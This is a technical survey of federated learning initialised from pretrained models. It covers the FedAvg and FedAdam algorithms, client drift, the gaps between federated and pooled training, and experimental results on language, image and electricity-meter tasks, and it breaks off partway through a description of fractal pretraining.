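# Starting federated learning from a pretrained language model instead of random weights

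## How federated training works and where the starting model enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change that training made. A central server combines the changes from many clients, updates the shared model and sends it out again. Each cycle is called a round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones would make excellent training data, but much of it is private and the volume is large.

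A neural network's weights are the many numbers that training adjusts. For years, researchers usually started federated training with random weights. Increasingly, they start with a network already trained on other data, often a large language model, and use the federated rounds to adapt it.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings, cross-device and cross-silo. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other gadgets, possibly billions of them. A round typically uses between 50 and 5,000, and a phone takes part only while it is charging, idle and on free wi-fi. Five per cent or more drop out partway. Most phones take part at most once, so a method cannot rely on clients keeping records from earlier rounds. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are hospitals, banks or data centres, usually between 2 and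 100 of them. They are nearly always available and can keep records from one round to the next.

### The objective and the loop

Let w stand for all the model's weights, and let F_i(w) be the average loss of the model on client i's examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Federated training looks for the w that minimises

f(w) = p₁F₁(w) + p₂F₂(w) + … + p_mF_m(w)

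Here m is the number of clients and the shares p_i add up to 1. Usually p_i = n_i/n, client i's number of examples divided by the total. Every example then counts equally, and f is the loss that pooled training (ordinary training with all the data in one place) would minimise. But only client i can compute F_i or its gradient, the direction in which F_i rises fastest.

A server could still follow the exact gradient of f by having each client compute its own gradient at the current model, then averaging these gradients and taking one step. Every step would require a full exchange of the model, over connections that are often slow. McMahan and colleagues instead let each client take many gradient steps before reporting back. On a next-word prediction task built from 10 million social media posts, their method needed 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that the one-step method reached in 820.

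*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) describes this family of methods as a single loop, FedOpt, with a choice of two optimisers, one for the clients and one for the server. An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights.

1. The inputs are a starting model x₀, the two optimisers with their learning rates (which set the size of each step), a number of local steps K and a number of rounds T.
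2. In round t the server selects a set of clients and sends them the current model x_t.
3. Each selected client copies x_t and runs K steps of the client optimiser on its own data, arriving at a local model y_i.
4. The client sends back the difference Δ_i = y_i − x_t.
5. The server averages these differences into a single update Δ_t. In the version that Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, set out, each client counts in proportion to its p_i.
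6. The server treats −Δ_t as though it were a gradient and passes it to the server optimiser, which produces x_{t+1}. The minus sign is there because gradients point uphill and the clients have moved downhill.

FedAvg, the standard method, uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for both optimisers and a server learning rate of 1. Step 6 then reduces to x_{t+1} = x_t + Δ_t, which is the average of the clients' local models.

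FedAdam keeps SGD on the clients and puts the Adam optimiser on the server. For each weight separately, the server maintains a running average of the updates and another of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)Δ_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)Δ_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t + η_s · m_t / (√v_t + τ)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how long past updates influence the running averages, η_s is the server's learning rate, and τ prevents division by values near zero. The division gives relatively larger steps to weights whose updates are usually tiny and smaller steps to weights with large updates. The server keeps the running averages, so the clients send no more data than they would under FedAvg.

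### How clients differ

Textbook training assumes IID (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning that every batch is a random draw from the same source. Clients' data are almost never IID. Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients by what varies. The inputs may differ while their meaning stays the same, as when two people write the same word in different handwriting. The mix of labels may differ, since kangaroos rarely appear in photographs taken outside Australia. One label may cover different things, as "house" does around the world. The same input may also call for different answers, which matters most for language because the likely next word depends on who is typing. Some clients also have far more data than others. Most experiments on artificial non-IID data imitate only differences in the mix of labels, by dividing an existing dataset according to its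 labels.

System heterogeneity means that clients differ in speed, memory, or how much local work they finish before the server moves on. This can change what the run optimises as well as how long it takes. Suppose all clients hold equal amounts of data but client i takes τ_i local steps. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) shows that FedAvg then converges towards a stationary point of the average of the F_i weighted by τ_i. This unintentionally gives faster clients more influence on the final model.

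### Language models, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. That token is already in the text, so no human has to label the text. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

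McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model with just under five million weights. By 2024 the largest models had hundreds of billions of weights, and developers trained them on up to tens of trillions of tokens, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on broad, general data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as medical notes or one company's documents. In federated fine-tuning, the clients hold the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining has normally already happened in a data centre.

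The size of language models is an obstacle to federated training. Daly and colleagues, who build Google's federated learning systems, wrote that deployed systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that the memory and computing power of phones had become the main bottleneck. This is one reason LoRA is popular, since it keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them.

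### One input among several

The starting model x₀ appears once in the loop, in the list of inputs, and using a pretrained network there requires no other change. For example, *SA-FedLora* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) initialises the server with a pretrained model and averages the clients' weights exactly as FedAvg does, although it also modifies the clients' loss.

Good settings for the other inputs depend on the starting model. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pretrained starts on four datasets and tuned learning rates separately for each combination of dataset and start. The federated methods ranked differently for the two starts. A number of local steps or a server optimiser chosen in experiments with random weights may therefore not be a good choice for a pretrained model.

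Nguyen and colleagues point out that most earlier work started from random weights. Researchers seldom defended this choice, but it suited the problems the field began with. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning for cases where the data on phones is better than any substitute a company could collect. For example, people's chat messages are quite unlike Wikipedia. Their models were also small enough to train from scratch. A random start needs no outside data, so it may be the only option where no suitable public data exists. Computer vision, where pretraining was already routine, was an early exception. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) treats training from scratch as a special case in an appendix.

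### A worked example of drift

An example with two clients and a one-weight model can show what a starting point can and cannot do. Client 1 has the loss (1/2)w², which is lowest at w = 0. Client 2 has the loss (3/2)(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4 and has three times the curvature. With equal shares, the average loss is w² − 6w + 12, which reaches its minimum of 3 at w = 3. There, client 1's gradient is +3 and client 2's is −3, so they cancel.

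If each client trains until it reaches its own optimum, client 1 returns 0, client 2 returns 4, and the server averages them to 2, where the average loss is 4. The starting value has no effect on this result, so a run that begins at 100 and a run that begins at 3, the right answer, both stand at 2 after one round. The average is wrong because it doesn't account for client 2's loss rising much faster than client 1's with distance from the optimum. This movement of local models away from each other and from the shared optimum is called client drift. *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning* (Shen, Sun and Tao, 2026) attributes it to this mismatch between the clients' optima.

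Shorter local training produces the same effect more weakly. The table shows FedAvg on these two clients with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Local steps per round | Final w | Average loss there | Rounds to cover 99.9% of the distance to the final w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 17 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 3.10 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 3.37 | 5 |
| Until each client reaches its optimum | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1 |

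More local work speeds up training but reduces accuracy. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, proved that for quadratic losses like these, local training amounts to gradient descent on a substitute loss with a different minimum. The server's optimiser mainly affects how fast training reaches that minimum, but shrinking the clients' learning rate during training moves the endpoint back towards the true optimum.

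Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated the largest possible displacement when the clients' curvatures lie between μ and L and every client trains to its own optimum. It is (L − μ)/(2μL) times the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the true optimum. Here μ = 1, L = 3 and the gradients have size 3, so the formula gives 1. This equals the gap between 3 and 2, so this pair of clients is a worst case for its curvatures. Wang's result does not cover methods that correct the local updates for drift.

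None of these endpoints depends on where the run began. McMahan and colleagues had already remarked that with very long local training on a convex problem (one with a bowl-shaped loss), the initial conditions should stop mattering. They also said the run would reach the global minimum, but the example shows that this fails when the clients' optima differ. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) shows more generally that, under its assumptions about the client optimisers, repeated rounds converge to a unique point, which need not be the optimum of f. So if each client's loss has a single minimum and the protocol stays the same, a better starting model makes the run converge sooner but does not change the point it reaches. A lasting gain from pretraining has to come from a loss with many minima or from stopping the run before it converges.

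Neural networks have many minima, and their starting weights matter. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and then averaged their weights. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, its loss on the full training set was clearly lower than that of the better network. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of a round. Researchers usually picture the effect of the starting weights in terms of loss basins, regions where the loss stays low along the straight line between any two models. The starting weights can determine which basin a run ends up in, and the quadratic example does not rule out that pretrained weights lead to a better one.

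The limit on rounds matters even in the one-weight example. With only five rounds and a start at w = 100, one local step per round ends at 34.8 and ten end at 2.42, so ten steps are the better choice. From w = 3.1, one local step per round ends at 3.03 and ten end at 2.39, so ten steps are worse. When rounds are limited, a few local steps per round are enough if the model starts close to the optimum, but not if it starts far away. Real runs always have a limited number of rounds. Avent and colleagues put a typical cross-device run at 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

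## The accuracy gap between federated and pooled training

Federated training usually produces a less accurate model than pooled training on the same data. Experiments on images and text have found that this gap is smaller when training starts from pretrained weights. They differ on how much of the gap remains, partly because researchers measure it differently.

The pooling gap is the score of pooled training minus the score of federated training. The heterogeneity gap is the score of federated training with IID clients minus its score with non-IID clients. Where a lower score is better, as with a loss, the subtraction runs the other way, so a positive gap always means that something was lost. To get the IID score, researchers shuffle all the data and deal it out to the clients at random, which they can only do in a simulation. The two federated runs then differ only in who holds which examples.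 When the clients are non-IID,

pooling gap = (pooled score − IID score) + heterogeneity gap

The part in brackets is the cost of averaging only once per round, which exists even when the clients are alike.

Neither gap says how much the model learned, and for that one also needs the round-zero score, the score of the starting model before any federated training. Suppose a pretrained model scores 80% at round zero, pooled training takes it to 82% and federated training to 81%. The pooling gap is one point, but federated training has delivered only half of the available improvement. Another model might start at 40% and reach 82% with pooled training and 79% with federated training. Its gap is three times as large, yet it has recovered 93% of the improvement. The general formula is

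recovered share = (federated score − round-zero score) / (pooled score − round-zero score)

### Clients that each hold one language

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrained Models for Multilingual Federated Learning*, used languages as a natural source of non-IID data. Each client held text in a single language in the non-IID runs and a random mixture of languages in the IID runs. They averaged the clients' models with FedAvg after every epoch, in which each client made one full pass over its own data.

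Their main task was language modelling with a compressed version of multilingual BERT that has 134 million weights. BERT models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so their scores are not comparable with those of models that predict the next word. The training text came from transcripts of European Union meetings (the Europarl corpus), with 20,000 samples in each of eight languages, and United Nations records, with 50,000 samples in each of six. Pretrained runs lasted up to 100 epochs and randomly initialized runs up to 200, and a run stopped early if its validation score had not improved for ten epochs. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely words.

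They also trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with 270 million weights, to sort news articles into ten categories. The training data had 8,000 articles in each of five languages. They allowed 10 epochs of training from pretrained weights and 50 from random ones.

| Task and start | Round zero | Pooled | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl, random (perplexity) | – | 7.9 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
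| Europarl, pretrained (perplexity) | 26.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| UN, random (perplexity) | – | 5.9 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| UN, pretrained (perplexity) | 16.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| News, random (accuracy, %) | – | 80.4 | 81.8 | 74.4 |
| News, pretrained (accuracy, %) | not reported | 88.1 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

When training started from random weights, separating the languages roughly doubled the perplexity on both corpora. The Europarl run ended at 21.6, not far below the 26.9 that the pretrained model scored without fine-tuning. It ended at 50.6 on English and 35.6 on Portuguese, both clearly worse than the untuned pretrained model, and Weller and colleagues thought training had diverged for some languages.

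When training started from pretrained weights, the heterogeneity gap on Europarl disappeared. On the UN corpus, the gap in perplexity fell from 5.0 to 0.6. Part of that drop occurred simply because all the perplexities were lower, but the ratio of non-IID to IID perplexity also fell, from 1.9 to 1.1. On news classification, the heterogeneity gap fell from 7.4 points to 1.6.

The Europarl result looks even better than this, because non-IID federated training beat pooled training, 5.4 to 6.7. Most of that advantage comes from Spanish, where the pooled pretrained run scored 13.9, while both federated runs scored about 6 and the pooled run from random weights scored 8.3. Without Spanish, the averages are 5.6 for pooled training, 5.6 for IID clients and 5.3 for non-IID clients. Without English as well, where the pooled run was also weak, they are 4.6, 4.8 and 4.7. The three methods therefore seem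 to have tied. The reported averages are over five random choices of which words to hide, so they probably do not reflect how much the results would vary between training runs.

Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned M2M-100, a translation model with 418 million weights. In the non-IID setup, each client held one translation direction, such as Arabic to Spanish. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. On UN documents, the untuned model scored 28.9, pooled training raised this to 35.8, and non-IID federated training reached 36.7. They suggested, but did not test, that averaging the clients' models might act as a regulariser, much as averaging several checkpoints of one run does. They left out the same model trained from random weights because its scores were extremely low, so the translation results cannot show how pretraining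 affects the gap.

### Larger gaps on images

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, measured the accuracy gap between federated and pooled training on image tasks. They ran FedAvg for 100 rounds, with five local epochs per round. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), they created ten clients with uneven mixes of labels. They drew each mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller parameter α makes the mixes more uneven. They used α = 0.3, which they considered mildly uneven.

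Two of the datasets had more realistic splits. The iNaturalist photographs, which cover 1,203 species, were divided by location, and the Cityscapes street scenes were divided by city. On Cityscapes the model labels every pixel, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The pretrained weights came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, except for Tiny-ImageNet, which is derived from ImageNet and so used weights pretrained on photographs of places.

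The conference version of the same paper (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2023) has two language tasks in its appendix. The first, with 660,000 clients, is judging the sentiment of tweets (Sent140) using DistilBERT, another compressed BERT. The second, with 606 clients, is predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays using a small recurrent network that the team pretrained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

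| Dataset | Random: federated | Random: pooled | Gap | Pretrained: federated | Pretrained: pooled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 9.0 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4 | 47.5 | 5.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 2.6 |
| iNaturalist, 39 clients | 20.9 | 48.5 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.4 | 11.8 |
| iNaturalist, 136 clients | 12.2 | 48.5 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 12.8 |
| Cityscapes | 41.0 | 57.2 | 16.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 3.5 |
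| Sent140 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 5.1 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 1.6 |
| Shakespeare | 46.4 | 59.1 | 12.7 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 7.0 |

Chen and colleagues found that pretraining helped both federated and pooled training on every dataset, and that it helped federated training more. Averaged over the two iNaturalist splits, the accuracy gap was 32.0 points from random weights and 12.3 from pretrained ones. When they varied one setting at a time, the benefit of pretraining grew as the label mixes became more uneven or the number of clients rose. They chose each dataset's learning rate by tuning FedAvg from random weights, which may have lowered the accuracy of the pretrained runs and so understated the benefit of pretraining.

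A smaller gap does not always mean a better federated model. On Cityscapes, Chen and colleagues also tried a network pretrained on computer-generated fractal images. Federated training then scored 64.9 and pooled training 67.2, a gap of 2.3 points. With ImageNet weights, the gap was larger, at 3.5 points, but the federated model scored 2.7 points higher.

Chen and colleagues' main tables have no IID runs, so they do not separate the effect of heterogeneity from the accuracy generally lost by training in rounds. Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) replicated the effect in *Initialization Matters* with all three conditions side by side. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.1 for the non-IID clients and α = 10 for the nearly IID ones.

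| Start | Pooled | IID clients | Non-IID clients | Pooling gap (non-IID) | Heterogeneity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.6 | 75.6 | 63.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Pretrained | 81.7 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gain from pretraining | 2.1 | 4.1 | 13.7 | | |

Pretraining helps most by far where the clients differ most. Heterogeneity accounted for three quarters of the gap between federated and pooled training with random starting weights, and just over half of it with pretrained ones. Pretraining also reduced the accuracy lost to training in rounds, from 4.0 points to 2.0, but it reduced the accuracy lost to heterogeneity by a larger factor.

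### Earlier evidence, including a contrary result

The advantage of a pretrained start appeared in results before any study focused on it. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* includes a short appendix comparing pretrained and random starts on the iNaturalist split with about 135 clients. Its pooled models reached 57.9% accuracy from pretrained weights and 51.4% from random ones. To allow for this difference, Hsu, Qi and Brown measured relative accuracy, which is federated accuracy divided by the pooled accuracy for the same start. In their best configuration, the pretrained start reached 50% of its pooled accuracy in 116 rounds and 90% in 420. The random start took 977 rounds to reach 10% and 3,733 to reach 50%, and it had not reached 90% after 20,000.

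These figures affect how to read the 32-point gap on iNaturalist. Chen and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds. Their clients did a different amount of local work, so the round counts are not directly comparable, but their randomly initialized model was probably still far from fully trained. If so, much of the gap reflects slow progress, and a longer run would close some of it. This is less likely for the smaller datasets, because in a related experiment on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Chen and colleagues trained the randomly initialized model for 50 extra rounds and saw no improvement.

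In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained small convolutional networks on data split across ten clients, each holding images from a single class. On CIFAR-10, pooled training reached 81.5%, FedAvg with IID clients 80.8%, and FedAvg with one-class clients only 43.9%. They then repeated the one-class run starting from a network already trained in the ordinary way. They reported that such networks learned nothing from the federated rounds, and that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell.

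Pretraining raised final accuracy in the paper's appendix table. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network finished at 61.7%, 18 points above the randomly initialized one, and the gap to pooled training shrank from 37.7 points to 19.8. On spoken keyword recognition, the pretrained network finished at 63.6% and the randomly initialized one at 40.8%. But the pretrained CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy during federated training, so it would have been better to use it without that training. The table gives only final accuracies, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

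Zhao and colleagues obtained better results by sending every client a pretrained network and a small sample of shared, balanced data. With a starting network of about 60% accuracy and a shared set equal to 10% of the clients' data, federated training reached about 73%. The clients could therefore improve a pretrained network, but only once their data was less one-sided. In Weller and colleagues' later experiments, each client held a single language. This split is less extreme than giving each client one class of image, because a client with one language still has varied words to predict, whereas a client with one image class can reduce its loss by always giving the same answer.

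### Does pretraining remove the effect of client differences?

Weller and colleagues advised practitioners to use pretrained models because they could then have federated learning with little or no loss of performance. Concluding from this that a pretrained start makes heterogeneity harmless requires several assumptions. The performance lost when training starts from random weights must be due to heterogeneity, and that loss must disappear when training starts from a pretrained model. It must disappear because federated training copes better with differences between clients, not because there was little left to learn. The clients in the experiments must also differ in the ways that real clients do.

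In the experiments that include an IID run for comparison, the losses from random weights come largely from heterogeneity. On the UN corpus, IID clients matched pooled training almost exactly, so nearly all of the increase in perplexity came from separating the languages across clients. In Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' experiment, heterogeneity accounted for 12 of the 16 points lost. Where there is no IID run and training was short, as on iNaturalist, the size of the loss is much less informative.

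Starting from a pretrained model rarely removes the accuracy loss entirely. With pretrained starts, the heterogeneity gap was 0.6 on the UN corpus, 1.6 points on news classification and 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. Europarl was the only experiment in this group with no gap. Some clients also fare worse than the average. In the news task, the non-IID model scored 84.5% on Russian articles, against 88.5% for pooled training and 89.1% with IID clients. Chen and colleagues also found that pretrained models still drifted apart during local training, so pretraining seems to shrink the gap by some means other than keeping the clients' models close together.

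The worry that there was little left to learn is justified for some tasks but not others. In Weller and colleagues' other translation test, which used Reddit comments, the untuned model scored 22.4, pooled training 23.6 and non-IID federated training 24.3. Neither kind of training changed the score much, so the absence of a gap is almost no evidence that federated training can match pooled training. Fine-tuning helped far more in language modelling. It cut the UN perplexity from 16.2 to 4.3 with pooled data and to 4.9 with non-IID clients, so federated training recovered 95% of the improvement from pooled training. On Europarl, federated training recovered the full improvement.

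Image and text classifiers are harder to judge because a pretrained network usually has no output layer for the new classes. Its accuracy at round zero is therefore about chance, however useful its internal features are. A more informative baseline would be the accuracy after freezing the network and training only a new output layer on whatever data the server has. None of the classification experiments above reports this baseline.

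The gap can also shrink simply because both models are close to the best possible score. Comparing error rates is one way to check for this. On CIFAR-10, the federated model made 2.1 times as many errors as the pooled one from random weights and 1.4 times as many from pretrained weights, so the improvement is more than an effect of higher scores. The evidence from Shakespeare is clearer. Pretraining raised federated accuracy by 6.2 points but pooled accuracy by only half a point, from 59.1% to 59.6%. A gap of 7 points remained.

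The weakest part of the claim concerns how the clients differ. In almost all of these experiments, a single model with enough capacity could serve every client well, because the clients hold different portions of one consistent task. The likely words in a Finnish sentence and the correct label for a photograph of a cat are the same for every client. Where clients need different answers to the same input, no single model can satisfy them all, even if it starts from pretrained weights. The gap between federated and pooled training would not reveal this problem, because pooled training has to compromise between the same conflicting answers. Federated training could match it perfectly while both served the clients badly.

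### Models with billions of weights

The models discussed so far all have fewer than half a billion weights, and the largest are for translation. The same question arises for large language models, but there the starting model is much more capable and clients typically use LoRA or a similar method. Few benchmarks yet compare federated training with both pooled and local-only training at this scale. Local-only training, in which each client fine-tunes the starting model on its own data and shares nothing, matters because it is what an organisation would do if it declined to take part.

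Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, ran such a comparison in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026). It tested nine models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models answered multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and classified the sentiment of financial texts (FPB and FiQA-SA). In the federated runs, five clients trained for four rounds of FedAvg with one local epoch per round. The pooled and local-only runs also lasted four epochs. The table shows the LoRA results for each dataset, averaged over the models tested on it.

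| Dataset | Models | Local-only (%) | Federated (%) | Pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 9 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| MedMCQA | 9 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| FPB | 7 | 63.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| FiQA-SA | 7 | 69.9 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The average accuracy gap between pooled and federated training is about two points or less, in line with the results on smaller pretrained models. Individual results vary much more. On MedMCQA, the medical model FineMedLM-o1 scored 64.6% with pooled training and 52.7% with federated training, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.9% pooled and 71.2% federated. All runs used one random seed, so it is unclear how much of this variation is chance. FineMedLM-o1 lost only 2.5 points when the clients used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, which suggests the 12-point loss was a bad run.

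The advantage over local-only training, between 10 and 21 points, probably overstates what real hospitals would gain. To make the medical clients non-IID, the company divided the questions by the letter of the correct answer, so one client might have many questions whose answer is C and another few. A client that trains alone on such data can learn to favour a letter, which lowers its score on the common test. Averaging across clients tends to cancel these preferences. Each local-only model also saw only about a fifth of the data. Real hospitals differ instead in their patients, specialities and ways of writing notes.

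The advantage also depends on the fine-tuning method. IA3 learns only scaling factors for the network's internal signals, so it has far fewer trainable weights than LoRA. With IA3 on FiQA-SA, Gemma 3 4B scored 85.6% on average when clients trained alone, 84.2% with pooled training and 86.8% with federated training, so sharing made little difference. With LoRA, the same model scored 71.1% when clients trained alone and 88.0% with federated training.

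The benchmark has no federated run with IID clients, so the heterogeneity gap at this scale is unknown. Its accuracy tables also leave out the untuned models. This is a serious omission because the models can already answer exam questions, and without their starting scores we can't tell whether local-only training made them better or worse. One of the nine models, II-Medical-8B, was built for medicine and had the best score in every MedQA and MedMCQA column. It scored 71.4% on MedQA after federated training, but an unknown part of that accuracy came from before that training.

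*FlowerTune* (2025) benchmarks federated fine-tuning for general language tasks, finance, medicine and coding. Its main experiments compare starting models, system costs and ways of combining updates across federated runs, rather than comparing federated with pooled training. Models already trained to follow instructions scored higher and more consistently than their base versions in all four areas. In medicine, most of the fine-tuned models did well on particular datasets but not across all of them. The Sherpa.ai benchmark would not detect this weakness, because it trains and tests on the same dataset in each run.

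## When the available pretrained model fits the clients' data badly

In most of the experiments where pretraining shrank the accuracy gap, the pretraining data resembled the clients' data. Networks pretrained on photographs were used to classify other photographs, and multilingual models were used on multilingual text. A group of hospitals with X-rays, or an electricity company with meter readings, may find no model pretrained on similar data, so a pretrained model can still be a poor starting point for them.

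Fit here means the advantage of starting from a pretrained model rather than random weights, for particular clients, a particular task and a fixed number of rounds. An excellent general-purpose model can therefore fit one group of clients badly, or fit some clients in a group better than others. A model's score before the first round is an unreliable guide to fit. Weller and colleagues' multilingual model had poor perplexity on UN documents before fine-tuning, yet it finished far ahead of the randomly initialised one. Good fit does not make weights trustworthy, since they can still have hidden flaws.

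### Chest X-rays and electricity meters

Chen and colleagues tested ImageNet weights on chest X-rays, a doubtful fit, with ten clients and the same mildly uneven label mixes as in their CIFAR-10 experiment. FedAvg reached 68.9% accuracy from random weights and 69.1% from ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet weights had raised accuracy by eight points. FedAvg reached 74.8% on the X-rays when it started from a network pretrained only on computer-generated fractals.

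Chen and colleagues attribute the result to how much X-rays differ from ImageNet photographs. That is plausible, but the ImageNet network was trained on labels, while the fractal network was trained to match pairs of images without labels, so the training method may account for some of the difference. The learning rate was again tuned for random weights and may also have suited one pretrained start better than the other. They give a single figure for each start and no pooled result.

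*Initialization Is Critical* (Chen, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) varies the pretraining data and keeps the method the same in a study of household electricity use. The researchers trained models to predict each half-hourly reading from a London smart meter using the previous 24 hours of readings. Fifteen households took part in the federated training, five in each round. Beforehand, the researchers pretrained the model on pooled data from five households, either from outside the fifteen or from among them. They tested a Transformer (the design behind current language models) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step). The table gives the mean squared error after federated training, where lower is better.

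| Pretraining data | Epochs of pretraining | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.136 | 0.090 |
| Five outside households | 1 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Five outside households | 5 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| Five outside households | 20 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Five participating households | 1 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Five participating households | 5 | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| Five participating households | 20 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

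Every pretrained start beat random weights on this measure. When the pretraining data came from outside households, though, 20 epochs gave worse results than five. On a second measure, mean absolute error, the LSTM did slightly worse after 20 epochs of outside pretraining than with none (0.162 against 0.160). The researchers think that long pretraining taught the model the habits of those five households. When the data came from participating households, the LSTM kept improving with longer pretraining.

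The Transformer results are less clear, because its lowest error came from five epochs of pretraining on non-participants' data. Each figure is the best test score at any point in a single run, so small differences mean little. Pretraining on participants' data also requires five households to hand over the readings that federated learning was meant to keep at home.

The households also needed different predictions from the same input. Chen, Farhadi and colleagues estimated how each household's consumption responded to the weather and found that the effect of temperature varied widely between households.

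They also tried a remedy that needs no pretraining data. Within a round, the server passes the model from client to client, so that each starts from the weights the previous one trained, and then averages all the local models. This brought the error down to 0.085 for the Transformer and 0.076 for the LSTM, lower than starting from any model pretrained on outsiders' data. Training on the pooled data reached 0.075 and 0.070. Each round takes longer, because the clients have to train one after another.

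### Languages that the pretrained model covers thinly

For language models, the most obvious cause of poor fit is that pretraining text is mostly in a few languages. *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) uses Salamandra, a model with two billion weights whose pretraining text covers 35 European languages. Each of eight clients held 48,960 instructions with answers in one language and trained LoRA weights. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of its word sequence the model's answer shares with a reference answer. The table averages it over languages with much, moderate and little pretraining text.

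| Languages | Untuned | Federated | Each client alone, on its own language | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Catalan, Danish | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Basque | 0.093 | 0.149 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

The thinly covered languages started lowest, gained the most from federated training and still finished lowest. All eight clients got a better model for their own language by training alone. The federated model's average shortfall was largest for the thinly covered group, at 0.038, twice the 0.019 for the best-covered group.

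This comparison has two weaknesses. The solo runs were allowed to go longer without improvement before stopping, and took between 19,000 and 79,000 optimisation steps each, while the whole federated run took about 11,000. ROUGE-L scores are also only loosely comparable between languages, because a good answer in a heavily inflected language such as Basque may match fewer words exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clients benefit unequally, but it doesn't establish that limited pretraining is the reason.

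Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024), in *DEPT*, identify the vocabulary as one possible cause of the poor fit. They note that English alone may need 150,000 tokens, while multilingual models divide about 250,000 among hundreds of languages. A poorly served language then has few tokens of its own, and the model has rarely seen them.

A language model pretrained on the wrong text might be no better than random weights, as in the chest X-ray result, but this is conjecture. Sant and colleagues did not test a random start, which would probably have failed because a model of that size cannot learn eight languages from 390,000 short examples. Even in Basque and Serbian, the tuned model did better than the untuned one. There is less evidence on specialist domains. The medical model's lead in the Sherpa.ai benchmark is consistent with better fit, but without untuned scores it is unclear whether fit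 explains the lead.

### Synthetic and self-supervised pretraining

If no available model fits the clients' data, someone has to produce a suitable starting model, and federated learning can be used to pretrain it or to adapt it later. Pretraining for federated learning produces weights that a later federated run will adapt. Federated pretraining produces general-purpose weights through the federated rounds themselves, and the owners can then adapt those weights by any method. Some approaches use one federated phase for pretraining and another for adaptation.

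Chen and colleagues' fractal method is purely pretraining for federated learning, and the server can do all of it.

1. The server draws 100,000 random codes. Each code is a set of two to four simple geometric transformations, and applying them repeatedly to a point traces out a fractal.
2. It picks a few codes and draws two different images from them. The fractals in both have the same underlying geometry but differ in detail and position.
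3. It trains the network to produce similar internal representations for the two images.
4. It repeats this for 100 epochs of a million pairs each and uses the resulting weights as the starting model.

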